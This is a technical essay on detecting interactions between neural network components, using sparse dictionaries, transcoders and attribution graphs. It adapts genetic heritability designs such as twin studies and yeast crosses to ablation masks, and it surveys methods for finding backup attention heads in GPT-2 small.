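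There is weaker evidence that the product terms are meaningful. The size of a pair's term hardly correlates with how often the two features occur together (r = 0.06), so the terms don't just reflect co-occurrence. GPT-4o-mini scored 70,000 pairs with sizeable terms on how well they matched the combined meaning of their two features, and 12% scored above 0.9. A steering test on GPT-2 small added the two single-feature directions without the product term. PolySAE's directions promoted the intended concept more than an ordinary SAE's for 21 of 27 concepts. For example, adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" led to "Keystone XL". A direct test of the product terms would add the pair's own direction and compare the result.

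### Reading products from the weights

In some architectures, an analyst can calculate pair terms without running the model. Many language models use gated layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input after passing one through an activation function. Without that activation function the layer is bilinear, and each output is a weighted sum of products of input values, xᵀWx. If x = Au + Bv, this equals

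A·uᵀWu + B·vᵀWv + AB·(uᵀWv + vᵀWu).

The last bracket is the pair term. With zero ablation, the pair interaction is exactly the negative of this term, because removing either feature also removes their product. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, cite earlier work in which removing the activation function hardly affected accuracy. The calculation is only approximate in existing gated models, but Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, find that individual neurons are close to bilinear when strongly active.

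A bilinear autoencoder applies the same algebra to a dictionary. It reconstructs xxᵀ, the table of products of every pair of activation values, and each of its features is a quadratic function with readable coefficients. The method suits multidimensional features, such as the circles in the last section, but it can't distinguish an activation from its negative. Dooms and colleagues found that versions with different constraints recovered the same subspaces but used different dictionary entries, so individual entries need careful interpretation.

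A pair term means different things in the two cases. In a bilinear layer, it shows that the network multiplies A and B. In a bilinear autoencoder, it may show only that they occur together, since xxᵀ contains the product AB even when the activation is just Au + Bv. (PolySAE is different again, because it multiplies learned sparse features rather than activation values.)

### From activations to the next computation

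A dictionary can describe an activation perfectly without showing how the network uses it. If the activation is Au + Bv and the next layer computes A AND B, an SAE for that activation needs no product term, because the interaction happens later. An activation can also contain a product term ABw even though no later component uses w.

A transcoder approximates the computation of a feed-forward block (an MLP) by using sparse features to predict the block's output from its input. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a test model with known features, the transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for an SAE.

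Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They replace all the MLPs with these features to get a replacement model. For a given prompt, they also add back the reconstruction errors and freeze the attention patterns (how much each position reads from the others) and the normalisation scale factors at their original values. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt, and the total input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors. An attribution graph draws each contribution as an edge.

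A feature's input is linear, but its activation is not, because the input must exceed a threshold. Suppose a feature receives 1 from A and 1 from B. With a threshold of 1.5 it needs both, and with a threshold of 0.5 either is enough. The graph has the same two edges in both cases. To tell an AND from an OR, an analyst can subtract one edge's contribution from the total of 2 and compare the result with the threshold.

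The graph also leaves out inactive features by default. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for known people suppress "can't answer" features, which therefore don't appear in the graph even though their absence affects the answer. They found the suppressed features by pairing a prompt that had a known name with one that had an unknown name, and looking at features that were active in at least one of the two. A backup that is inactive on the prompt is also missing from the graph by default.

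### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing attention leaves unexplained why a head reads from one position rather than another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally", the original graph attributes the answer to the earlier "Sally" token but doesn't show how the model located that token.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of this gap. A head computes an attention score by multiplying a function of the activation at the reading position (the query) with a function of the activation at the position it might read from (the key). If SAEs describe both activations as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

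score = Σ (strength of query feature i) × (strength of key feature j) × wᵢⱼ, plus bias and error terms.

Each pair term is an interaction, since it vanishes if either feature is absent. For "Sally", the important heads combined a general search for names with a specific search for the names of aunts and uncles. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the key side made the model predict generic aunt names instead. Kamath and colleagues had to change about 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the others. They suspect that later heads compensate when their attention isn't frozen, which would make those heads backups.

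Heads can also respond to whether two features match. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model uses one set of heads whose scores rise for banana with yellow and fall for banana with red, and another set that does the opposite. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones on the query side changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A separate score for "yellow" could not describe these heads, because the effect of "yellow" depends on the object.

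The method explains attention scores before the softmax, so an analyst still has to check by hand why other positions received less attention. It also uses SAEs in place of transcoders, so the steps through MLPs are no longer linear.

### Matching outputs by another route

A replacement model can produce the right outputs through the wrong interactions. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). A LessWrong post on the same work gives the details. The network's first layer computes the parts of the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs with no active features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table, with four features for the four input combinations that make the expression true and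 four more that correct the intermediate values. The transcoder's graph would run straight from the inputs to the answer, even though the real network can't compute the answer when its second-layer neuron is ablated.

The training penalty encourages this, because activating a new feature adds much more to the penalty than letting an active one write to another layer. The evidence from real models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders limited to one layer each had similar numbers across layers. A commenter on the post objected that the toy test should include inputs other than the 16 used in training, since an unfaithful circuit matters mainly when it makes wrong predictions on new inputs.

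Single-layer transcoders can also represent interactions that the network doesn't have. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained one on a network that takes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input separately. When a single data point with three non-zero coordinates made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that combination. Olah removed the feature by also training the transcoder to match the network's derivatives.

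Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's derivatives had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those of the original MLP. Nearly all of that came from features that copy individual neurons, and the other features reached about 0.05 on their own. Keeping only the most active neurons and adding a learned linear correction reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the activations worse. A similarity of 1 may not be the right target, because Olah expects neurons that serve several features to add irrelevant detail to the derivatives.

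Replacement models vary widely in how often their outputs match the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement for an 18-layer transformer, without error corrections, chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident. Even a replacement that matched every output could use a different mechanism, as the lookup table shows.

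Interventions are more informative. Ameisen and colleagues made the same interventions on the original model and on the error-corrected replacement. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but they diverged considerably more over further layers. An attribution graph is therefore more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

### Checks for a dictionary

1. **Measure the error where features co-occur.** Label inputs for A and B from the text or with probes, because the dictionary's own features may have holes. Then report the error separately for inputs with both, only A, only B and neither. Random text contains few inputs with both, so, as with a rare route in a probe, it is better to write or search for them. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, multiply the overlap between two directions by how often and how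 strongly they are active together. The last two factors can help to choose pairs, but a small overlap is no reason to skip one, since u and v are orthogonal in the example.

2. **Compare with an unrelated pair.** Error can rise on co-occurring inputs even if the network only adds. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of three features that share two dimensions. The decoder is exact when one feature is active, but equal amounts of all three cancel out and look like an empty input. (A later section covers false interactions from imperfect features.)

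3. **Fit a product to the residual.** Regress x − x̂ on the two feature strengths and their product, then test the fit on held-out inputs. Also calculate the average activation with both features, minus the averages with only A and only B, plus the average with neither. The table shows why both are useful. It assumes that active features have strength 1 and uses c = 1/3 for the bent features.

| | w left out | Conjunction has its own feature | A and B bent towards w |
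|---|---|---|---|
| Error with A alone, share of squared length | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Error with both, share of squared length | 33% | 0% | 4% |
| Product coefficient in the residual | w | Cannot be fitted, since the features for A and B are never active together | w |
| Four-group average of the activation | w | w | w |

4. **Ablate the features separately and together.** Subtract them from the real activation instead of replacing it with the reconstruction, so that the leftover error stays the same, and calculate the pair interaction in the model's output. This can still miss a product. If the output depends only on w, subtracting u, v or both does nothing, and the interaction is zero. Removing A or B from the text also removes w, which gives the correct interaction of −1. It is therefore worth ablating the fitted w as well.

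5. **Repeat the ablations in any replacement model.** Compare its pair interactions with those of the original, as well as its outputs. Training a second transcoder from a different random start also helps to identify unstable features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski did this with dictionaries of a million features, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run.

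## Measuring total interaction: which genetic designs transfer

All the checks so far require a candidate to test, such as a head to patch, a feature to subtract or a pair of components to ablate together. Geneticists often had no candidate genes, so they developed designs that estimate the total variance due to interaction without identifying the genes responsible. Some of these designs work better on networks than on people.

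### Comparing relatives

Relatedness, r, is the chance that two relatives share a given variant through common descent. Additive effects make their traits covary by rV_A, where V_A is the additive variance. A pair interaction makes them alike only if they share both variants, which has probability r² when people inherit the two independently. Jodeiry and colleagues write out the full series, which apart from dominance and the environment is

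covariance = rV_A + r²V_AA + r³V_AAA + …

Here V_AA is the variance due to interactions between pairs of variants, and V_AAA is the variance due to interactions among three. If a trait is purely additive, covariance plotted against relatedness is a straight line. Interactions bend the line upwards, because they make close relatives disproportionately alike.

Twin studies use two points on this curve. Identical twins have r = 1 and fraternal twins have r = ½. If V_C is the variance due to the environment that twins share, and there are no interactions beyond pairs, the covariances are:

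- identical twins: V_A + V_AA + V_C
- fraternal twins: ½V_A + ¼V_AA + V_C
- twice the gap between them: V_A + 1.5V_AA

The usual estimate of heritability is twice the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. Taking the difference removes the shared environment, provided that it is equally similar for both kinds of twins, and doubling the result gives V_A exactly when nothing interacts. Otherwise, the estimate also includes interaction variance as if it were additive, multiplied by 1.5 for pair interactions, 1.75 for three-way interactions, and a factor approaching 2 for higher orders. The excess lowers the estimate for the shared environment, which becomes V_C − 0.5V_AA when all interactions are pairwise.

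These errors can be large. *Beneath the surface of the sum* uses a study of school performance with correlations of 0.86 for identical twins and 0.49 for fraternal twins. The usual formulas give 74% additive variance and 12% shared environment. But a trait with 20% additive variance, 35% from pair interactions and 30% from the shared environment would have nearly the same correlations, 0.85 and 0.49.

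Comparing other relatives reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Doubling the covariance between parents and children gives V_A + ½V_AA + ¼V_AAA and so on. In *Assumption-Free Estimation of Heritability*, Visscher, Medland and colleagues (2006) used siblings, who share half of their variants only on average, and tested whether pairs that share more are also more alike in the trait. This avoids comparing different kinds of relatives, who may have had different environments. However, the slope of rV_A + r²V_AA with respect to r, the fraction shared, is V_A + V_AA at r = ½, so pairwise interactions still count in full.

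### Limiting pathways and phantom heritability

In *The mystery of missing heritability* (2012), Zuk, Hechter and colleagues argued that interactions could explain much of the gap between the heritability estimated from twin studies and the heritability explained by the variants known at the time. In their limiting-pathway model, a trait equals the lowest of several inputs, as when the scarcest ingredient limits a chemical reaction. Each input is a sum of many genetic and environmental effects, so all the interaction comes from taking the minimum.

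One of their examples has four pathways, each 50% heritable, and a shared environment that accounts for 27% of the trait's variance. The correlations are 62.4% for identical twins and 35.4% for fraternal twins, which look like those of many real traits. Doubling the difference between them gives an estimated heritability of 54.0%, but the true narrow-sense heritability is 25.4%. Geneticists who found every relevant variant would explain only 47% of the estimated heritability. Zuk and colleagues call the other 53% "phantom heritability". The twin formulas would also estimate the shared environment's share of the variance at only 8%, instead of 27%.

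The disease version of the model is an OR, because a person becomes ill if any pathway falls below a threshold. If effects are additive, 71 known places in the genome explain 21.5% of the heritability of Crohn's disease. If there are three limiting pathways, the total heritability is much smaller, the same places explain 57.5% of it, and interaction accounts for 80% of the heritability that seemed to be missing. Zuk and colleagues could not tell from the available data which model was right. For schizophrenia, an additive model and a two-pathway model both fitted the risks to relatives well, although phantom heritability was zero in the additive model and 46% in the two-pathway model.

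They also proposed a way to avoid the bias. At low relatedness, r² is much smaller than r, so the slope of the curve there gives the additive variance regardless of interactions. In simulations of the four-pathway trait, with samples of 1,000 people from an isolated population, the estimates averaged 25.8%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 percentage points.

Stringer, Derks and colleagues (2013) gave the main reply in *Assumptions and Properties of Limiting Pathway Models for Analysis of Epistasis*. They asked what else must be true of a trait with a particular pair of twin correlations and several limiting pathways. The table gives their results for four independent pathways.

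| Trait | Identical-twin correlation | Fraternal-twin correlation | Twin estimate of heritability | True heritability | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating high-fat dairy food | 0.23 | 0.13 | 20% | 14% | 6% |
| Triglycerides in blood | 0.55 | 0.28 | 54% | 28% | 16% |
| Height | 0.89 | 0.47 | 84% | 33% | 39% |

For height, the model works only if the shared environment accounts for 39% of the variance, compared with 5% under the additive assumption. With ten pathways, that share would have to be 61%. Stringer and colleagues consider shares this large unreasonable for highly heritable traits, partly because adoption studies tend to support the twin estimates.

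They also doubt the model's other assumptions. If the pathways for height have a correlation of 0.2, phantom heritability falls from 61% to 43%. In a two-pathway model, phantom heritability roughly halves if the pathways' averages differ by one standard deviation. Biochemists have also found that control over a reaction chain is usually spread across many enzymes, with no single limiting step.

This is a strong objection to very large phantom heritability, but moderate amounts remain possible. With two pathways, a quarter of the twin estimate for triglycerides would be phantom, and the shared environment would need to be only 7%. Stringer and colleagues also point out that the same equations describe several diseases that doctors have given one name. In that case, the apparent interaction would come from treating a mixture of diseases as a single trait.

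Evidence on the shared environment is mixed. *Using Extended Genealogy to Estimate Components of Heritability* compares 38,167 Icelanders across 23 traits, and attributes most of the excess similarity of close relatives to shared environment and little to interaction. By contrast, Jodeiry and colleagues cite heritability estimates for alcohol use disorder of 51% from twins, 36% from adoption studies and 13% from unrelated people. Adoption removes much of the shared environment, yet the adoption estimate is still well above the one from unrelated people, although its confidence interval is wide (22–50%).

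The contribution of non-additive effects probably differs between traits. *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* compares heritability estimates from twin studies with those from whole-genome sequencing. For height, the estimates are about 0.8 and 0.7, which leaves little difference to explain. For body-mass index, they are about 0.7 and 0.3, and the paper suggests that non-additive effects may explain much of the difference.

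### Comparing unrelated people

Unrelated people also differ slightly in how much of their genome they share, and a large sample contains billions of pairs. Researchers can estimate V_A by testing whether pairs who share slightly more are more alike, and V_AA by using the square of each pair's relatedness.

*Estimation of non-additive genetic variance in human complex traits* (Hivert, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to 70 traits in 254,679 people from the UK Biobank. On average, additive effects of common variants explained 20.7% of a trait's variance, and dominance, the interaction between a person's two copies of the same variant, explained 0.1%. Interactions between pairs of different variants explained 5.8% (95% confidence interval −0.5% to 12.2%).

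Larger studies also found that dominance explains very little trait variance. Pazokitoroudi, Chiu and colleagues found an average of 0.13% across 50 traits in *Quantifying the contribution of dominance deviation effects to complex trait variation* (2021), and estimated that it was unlikely to exceed 1% for any of them. Palmer, Zhou and colleagues found a median of 0.06% across 1,060 traits in *Analysis of genetic dominance in the UK Biobank* (2021).

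Near-zero dominance variance is weak evidence about interaction between different genes. The closest counterpart of dominance in a network is curvature in a single component's effect, which causes the own-path error in attribution patching. Dominance variance can also be negligible even when many individual genes act nonlinearly. *Deviations from genetic additivity driven by rare variants at biobank scale* finds that, in about a third of the cases tested, a protein's level responds nonlinearly to the number of copies of variants in its gene. *A Model of Compound Heterozygous, Loss-of-Function Alleles* shows that, under certain models of gene action, twin studies should find substantial non-additive variance even though studies of unrelated people find almost none.

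The estimate for pair interactions is too imprecise to support many conclusions. If relatedness typically varies by less than half a percentage point, its square varies by only a few parts in 100,000. Hivert and colleagues used two statistical methods, which gave averages of 5.8% and −5.4%, and one trait had an impossible estimate of −80%. They calculate that detecting a true value of 5% with reasonable reliability would take about two million people.

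Common variants also poorly capture interactions among rarer ones. If each measured variant is a proxy for a causal one, with a squared correlation of 0.64, the additive estimate keeps 64% of its value, but the estimate of a pairwise interaction keeps 0.64², or 41%. Jodeiry and colleagues argue that interactions between variants regulating the same gene can be especially large when the variants are rare. *Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* looks for interactions between nearby variants in 25 traits and finds the most significant evidence of them in height.

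### Controlled crosses in yeast

Yeast researchers avoid most of these problems by crossing two strains and measuring the offspring. At each site where the parents differ, an offspring inherits either parent's variant with equal probability, so its genome resembles an ablation mask with p = 0.5. Researchers can measure the total genetic variance directly by growing copies of the same offspring in the same conditions, and then subtract the additive part.

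Bloom, Kotenko and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation*, studied 20 traits in a very large cross. On average, additive effects explained 43% of the variance and pair interactions explained 9%. Additive effects therefore made up about 83% of the two combined, compared with 67% for a trait built entirely from separate two-part ORs or ANDs at the same frequency. The same group's earlier cross, summarised in The Molecular Ecologist's *Where's the heritability?* (2013), used 1,008 offspring strains and 46 traits. Individual places in the genome accounted for a median of 88% of the narrow-sense heritability. With only 100 strains they accounted for less, so a smaller study would have seemed to be missing much of the additive variance.

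*Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* uses a yeast population with more than two parents. Across ten growing conditions, 57% of the strongest interactions between pairs of chromosomes were statistically significant, but they explained a median of 1.5% of the variance beyond an additive model. Narrow-sense and broad-sense heritability still differed substantially in several conditions. Many weak interactions can therefore add up to a noticeable total.

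Stringer and colleagues warn against applying yeast results to people, because interaction variance tends to be largest when every variant has a frequency of one-half.

### Using ablation masks as twins

Pairs of ablation masks can take the place of relatives. The mask version of the twin design, including its numbers, is derived here from the covariance formula for relatives. An analyst can run it as follows:

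1. Choose the components, the replacement value and the probability p that a mask keeps each component.
2. Draw a random mask. Then draw a partner by going through the components one at a time. With probability ρ, copy the state from the first mask. Otherwise, draw a new state using p.
3. Run the network with both masks on the same input and record the two outputs.
4. Repeat with many pairs and calculate the covariance of their outputs for that input.
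5. Do the same for several values of ρ and average the covariances over inputs.

The degree of agreement ρ replaces relatedness. If V₁ is the additive variance, V₂ the variance from pair interactions and Vₖ the variance from interactions among k components, the covariance is

C(ρ) = ρV₁ + ρ²V₂ + ρ³V₃ + …

The reason is the same as for relatives. In the functional ANOVA, the term for a set of k components averages to zero if the partner mask redraws any of them. It therefore adds to the covariance only if the partner copies all k, which has probability ρᵏ. The formula is exact for any p if the masks keep or ablate components independently. Mathematicians who study Boolean functions call this sum noise stability, although they usually add the squared mean of the output.

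For the two-part OR at p = 0.5, V₁ = 0.125 and V₂ = 0.0625, so the total variance is 0.1875. Identical masks have a covariance of 0.1875, and masks with ρ = 0.5 have a covariance of 0.0625 + 0.0156 = 0.0781. Twice the difference between these covariances is 0.2188, or 117% of the total variance, while the true additive share is 67%.

The table gives the twin formula's result for other mechanisms, along with the estimate from the slope at low ρ, C(0.1)/0.1. All figures are percentages of the total variance at p = 0.5.

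| Mechanism | Twin formula | Slope at ρ = 0.1 | True additive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate contributions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OR or AND of two components | 117% | 70% | 67% |
| XOR of two components | 150% | 10% | 0% |
| OR of eight components | 181% | 4.5% | 3.1% |

In people, the twin formula can hide interaction because nobody knows the size of the shared environment. A network with a fixed input has no such environment, so any excess over 100% in the formula's estimate must come from interaction. Pair interactions add half their size to the excess, and higher-order interactions add between three-quarters and all of theirs. The interaction share therefore lies between the excess and twice the excess. For the two-part OR, an excess of 17 points implies an interaction share of 17–33%, and the true share is 33%.

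The input can still act like a shared environment if the analyst pools outputs from different inputs. Easy inputs tend to have high outputs under most masks, so outputs would appear to covary even under independent masks. The analyst can avoid this by subtracting each input's average output before pooling, then checking that the covariance at ρ = 0 is close to zero. The twin formula cancels this spurious covariance, but dividing by a low ρ magnifies it.

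Running the same mask on different inputs is also useful, much like studying identical twins raised apart. In the first section's mixture, A handles half of the inputs and B handles the other half. At p = 0.5, the output has a variance of 0.25 on each input, all of it additive, so the twin formula gives 100% and misses the mixture. But if the two runs use independently chosen inputs, identical masks have a covariance of only 0.125. Half of the variance therefore depends on which input the network receives. (The section on different mechanisms returns to this problem.)

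### How many runs it takes

The slope at low ρ gives a noisy estimate in networks, as it does in genetics. With N pairs of masks, the standard error of the additive share is roughly 1/(ρ√N). At ρ = 0.1, 10,000 pairs give an error of about 10 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point takes a million pairs. The twin formula needs far fewer pairs. With 10,000, the formula's error is about 2 points if the analyst already knows the total variance accurately.

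We can also draw independent masks and compare each mask with every other, as Hivert and colleagues do with unrelated people. For one of their two methods, the standard error of the pair-interaction share is about 1/(Nv), where N is the number of people and v is the variance of relatedness between them. In their sample v is about 0.00002, as if the genome had 50,000 independent components. For random masks of n components, v is 1/n, so the standard error is about n/N. With the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, 7,200 masks would give a standard error of about 2 percentage points. There are 10,296 pairs of heads, so we could measure the total with too few masks to fit a separate term for each pair. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes that each predictor explains little of the output, whereas on a fixed input the mask completely determines the output.

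Masking also avoids two difficulties that Hivert and colleagues faced. They found that their estimates of additive and interaction variance interfere with each other because they have to estimate each variant's frequency from the sample. An experimenter sets p, and so knows it exactly. Masks also record the components themselves, so nothing is lost by measuring a nearby stand-in.

Comparing all pairs becomes impractical when there are many components. Shah and colleagues divided an image classifier into 22,720 components, and reducing the error to 2 points would take more than a million masks. Deliberately correlated masks work much better here because their error depends on the number of pairs and barely on the number of components. With only a few hundred components, it is simpler to fit an additive model to random masks and measure how much it leaves unexplained on new masks.

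A high ablation rate breaks the whole network and a low one hides its backups, and neither method solves this problem. When a group of backups is already suspected, it is better to randomise only that group and leave the rest of the network intact. At p = 0.9, the twin formula for a two-part OR gives 141%, which is a clearer warning than the 117% at p = 0.5.

At p = 0.5, an analyst can also compare each mask with its complement, which keeps exactly the components that the original ablates. This comparison has no counterpart in human families. Here ρ = −1, so the covariance is −V₁ + V₂ − V₃ and so on. Subtracting it from C(1) and halving the result leaves the sum of the odd orders, V₁ + V₃ + V₅ and so on. For the two-part OR, this gives (0.1875 + 0.0625) / 2 = 0.125, which equals the additive variance.

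### Selection and the sign of an interaction

All these covariances use squared effects, so they can't distinguish an OR from an AND. Multi-generation breeding experiments can, because the long-term response to selection depends on whether effects reinforce or replace each other. *Beneath the surface of the sum* explains that the response over one generation depends only on additive variance. Over many generations, interactions that amplify effects in the direction of selection create new additive variance and speed up the response, while those that dampen effects slow it down.

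One can apply selection to masks by keeping those with high outputs, counting how often each component appears in them, and drawing new masks that include each component independently at its observed frequency. For the OR at p = 0.5, the average output starts at 0.75. Keeping only the successful masks raises it to 1, and each component is present in two-thirds of them. New masks drawn at that rate average 0.889, so 56% of the gain is kept. For the AND, the only successful mask has both components, so every new mask also succeeds and 100% of the gain is kept.

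The additive share is 67% for both mechanisms. Very weak selection would give that same figure for each, so it could not distinguish them. Strong selection can, but when there are only two known components, it is easier to measure the interaction between them. Selection is more useful for testing the overall direction of interaction in a large group of components.

The table compares what each design needs and how well it transfers.

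| Genetic design | What it needs in genetics | What replaces it in a network | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical and fraternal twins | Many twins, with equally similar environments for both kinds | Mask pairs with ρ = 1 and ρ = 0.5 on the same input | Yes. It puts bounds on total interaction, and no shared environment can hide the excess. |
| Slope at low relatedness | People from an isolated population who share long stretches of DNA | Mask pairs with low ρ | Yes. It estimates the additive share but needs many runs. |
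| Relatives raised apart | Adoption records | The same mask on different inputs | Yes. It measures how far effects depend on the input. |
| Unrelated samples | Hundreds of thousands of people for additive variance and millions for pair interactions | Independent random masks, each compared with all the others | Yes for a few hundred components, but not for many thousands. |
| Controlled crosses | Two parent strains and thousands of offspring in controlled conditions | Masks that keep each component with probability 0.5 | Yes for a small group of components. Ablating half of a whole network usually breaks it. |
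| Selection response | Several generations of breeding | New masks drawn at the frequencies found in the best ones | Partly. It can show the direction of interaction, but each round changes p. |

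## Searching for the components that interact

The designs in the last section measure the total amount of interaction but don't identify the components responsible. The simplest way to find them is to test every pair. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, 487,344 triples, and about 17 million groups of four.

Gong and colleagues took 2.9 seconds to ablate each of those heads once on 48 prompts. At that speed, testing every pair would take three and a half minutes, every triple 2.7 hours, and every group of four about four days. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and ablating each one once took 180 seconds, so the pairs would take about 26 hours and the triples a year. Testing every pair of heads is therefore practical, but testing every pair of smaller components is much harder. GPT-2 small has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, which form 679 million pairs, and testing them all would take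 about five months.

### Pair scans and marginal tests in genetics

A million gene variants form 500 billion pairs. Testing them all with a 5% chance of any false positive requires a p-value threshold of about 10⁻¹³, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁸ in an ordinary genome-wide study. Detecting an effect of the same size at the stricter threshold takes only 1.7 times as many people, but interactions are also harder to detect because they tend to explain little variance, as the last section showed.

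Marginal epistasis tests avoid the pairs by testing one variant against all the others at once. Crawford, Zeng and colleagues introduced the approach in 2017 with a test called MAPIT. For variant k, the model is

trait = additive effects + x_k(α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …) + noise,

where the bracket covers every other variant. The test estimates the variance of the α coefficients and checks whether it is above zero. This takes one test per variant, and it can detect many partners that are each too weak to find alone, but it doesn't identify them. Fu, Pazokitoroudi and colleagues (2023) developed a faster version, FAME, and applied it to about 300,000 people. Of 15,601 associations already known from genome-wide studies, 16 showed significant marginal epistasis.

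A marginal test is simpler in a network. For each random mask over the components other than A, you run the network with and without A and record the difference in output. If A doesn't interact with anything, this difference is the same under every mask, so any variance in it comes from interaction. The table gives the result when each component is present half the time.

| Mechanism | A's effect under different masks | Variance of A's effect | Average pair interaction of A and B |
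|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate contributions of 0.5 | always 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OR of two | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | +1 |
| AND of two | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Majority vote of three | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| XOR of three (works if an odd number are present) | −1 or 1 | 1 | 0 |

The marginal test detects the last two mechanisms, which a search based on average pair interactions would miss. Testing every head of GPT-2 small under 100 shared masks takes 14,500 runs, slightly more than the 10,441 needed to scan all pairs from the intact model. For the image classifier discussed earlier, which has 22,720 components, the test takes 2.3 million runs, while scanning all pairs takes 258 million. A regression that predicts a component's effect from the states of the others then helps identify which of them it interacts with.

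The test can still miss large groups of backups. In an OR of eight components, A matters in only one mask out of 128, so testing 100 masks would miss its effect almost half the time.

### Searching for the backups of a known set

Finding backups is much faster when a researcher already knows part of the mechanism. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, starts with a known set of components, S:

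1. Ablate each remaining component on its own and record the change in output.
2. Ablate all of S together.
3. With S still ablated, ablate each remaining component again and record the further change.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3, and rank the components by the result.

The size of a change is the variance, across all possible next tokens, of the shift in the model's raw score, with each token weighted by its original probability, so the method can be used without knowing the right answer. When S is the three name movers, scoring the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small takes 283 runs per prompt.

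Gong and colleagues prove that scores from the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. Suppose the output is q + (1 − q)b, where b is the backup's activation and q is 1 when S is present and 0 when it is missing. Another component is equally active, but the output doesn't depend on it. In the intact model, both components have an activation of 1, a gradient of 0 and no effect when ablated, so any score based on these three quantities is the same for both. Once S is missing, ablating the backup lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating the other component still has no effect.

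The proof applies only to scores that treat each component separately in the intact model. Denoising would still find this backup, because the formula is an ordinary OR. Comparing components with each other can also find backups without ablation. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their activity correlated with the name movers' activity, the AUROC for finding the eight known backups was 0.93.

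They also prove that the change in a component's effect equals the sum of its interactions with every subset of S. If S contains s and t, the change for component u is

I(u, s) + I(u, t) + I(u, s, t).

This is the same as the pair interaction between u and the whole of S, so one comparison covers every order of interaction. However, terms with opposite signs can cancel, and because the ranking uses the size of each effect, it can miss a change of sign. For example, L11H2 switches from harming the right answer to helping it when the name movers are removed, but its effect on the logit difference gets smaller, so a ranking by growth in this measure would place the head low.

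The table compares several ways of finding the eight backups.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Effect of single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect, counting only pair interactions | 0.927 |
| Growth in the best gradient method's score | 0.938 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
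| Ratio of the two effects | 0.984 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. The AUROC makes the search look more useful than it is in practice, since only four of the eight backups rank in the top eight and about six in the top 20. Ranking by the ratio puts all eight in the top 20, but the ratio can become unstable when the effect in the intact model is close to zero.

The starting set has to be mostly right. Starting from one name mover is enough to reach an AUROC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to a starting set of the three name movers lowers it to 0.74. Starting from other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth, gave about 0.40.

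To test whether the top eight heads compensate, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze those eight at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the known backups and 0.27 when they froze random heads.

The evidence from other mechanisms and models is weaker. Across twelve tests on four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between a head's growth and its measured compensation averaged only 0.12, although it was positive in eleven. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads together with ten heads chosen by each method. On average across model families, removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 6.7 times as much damage as removing random heads, but removing those chosen by a gradient method did 6.9 times as much. Conditional co-ablation therefore has a clear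 advantage only on the known backups in GPT-2 small.

### Do the backups interact with the name movers?

As a group, the backups interact strongly with the name movers. Ablating the three name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28, ablating the eight backups lowers it by 0.30, and ablating all eleven lowers it by 1.30. The interaction between the two groups is therefore 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. The interactions within each group are slightly negative (−0.02 and −0.07), so the interaction between the groups accounts for all of the excess over 0.67, the sum of the eleven separate effects.

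But Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight backups, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, hardly interact with the name movers. Four of the other five have interactions of +0.07 to +0.60, which could account for the interaction between the groups, so the group results don't conflict.

The three heads are harder to reconcile with Gong and colleagues' ranking. If removing the name movers left these heads unchanged, they would probably rank near the middle. The AUROC would then be about 0.81 even with the other five backups at the top, well below 0.941.

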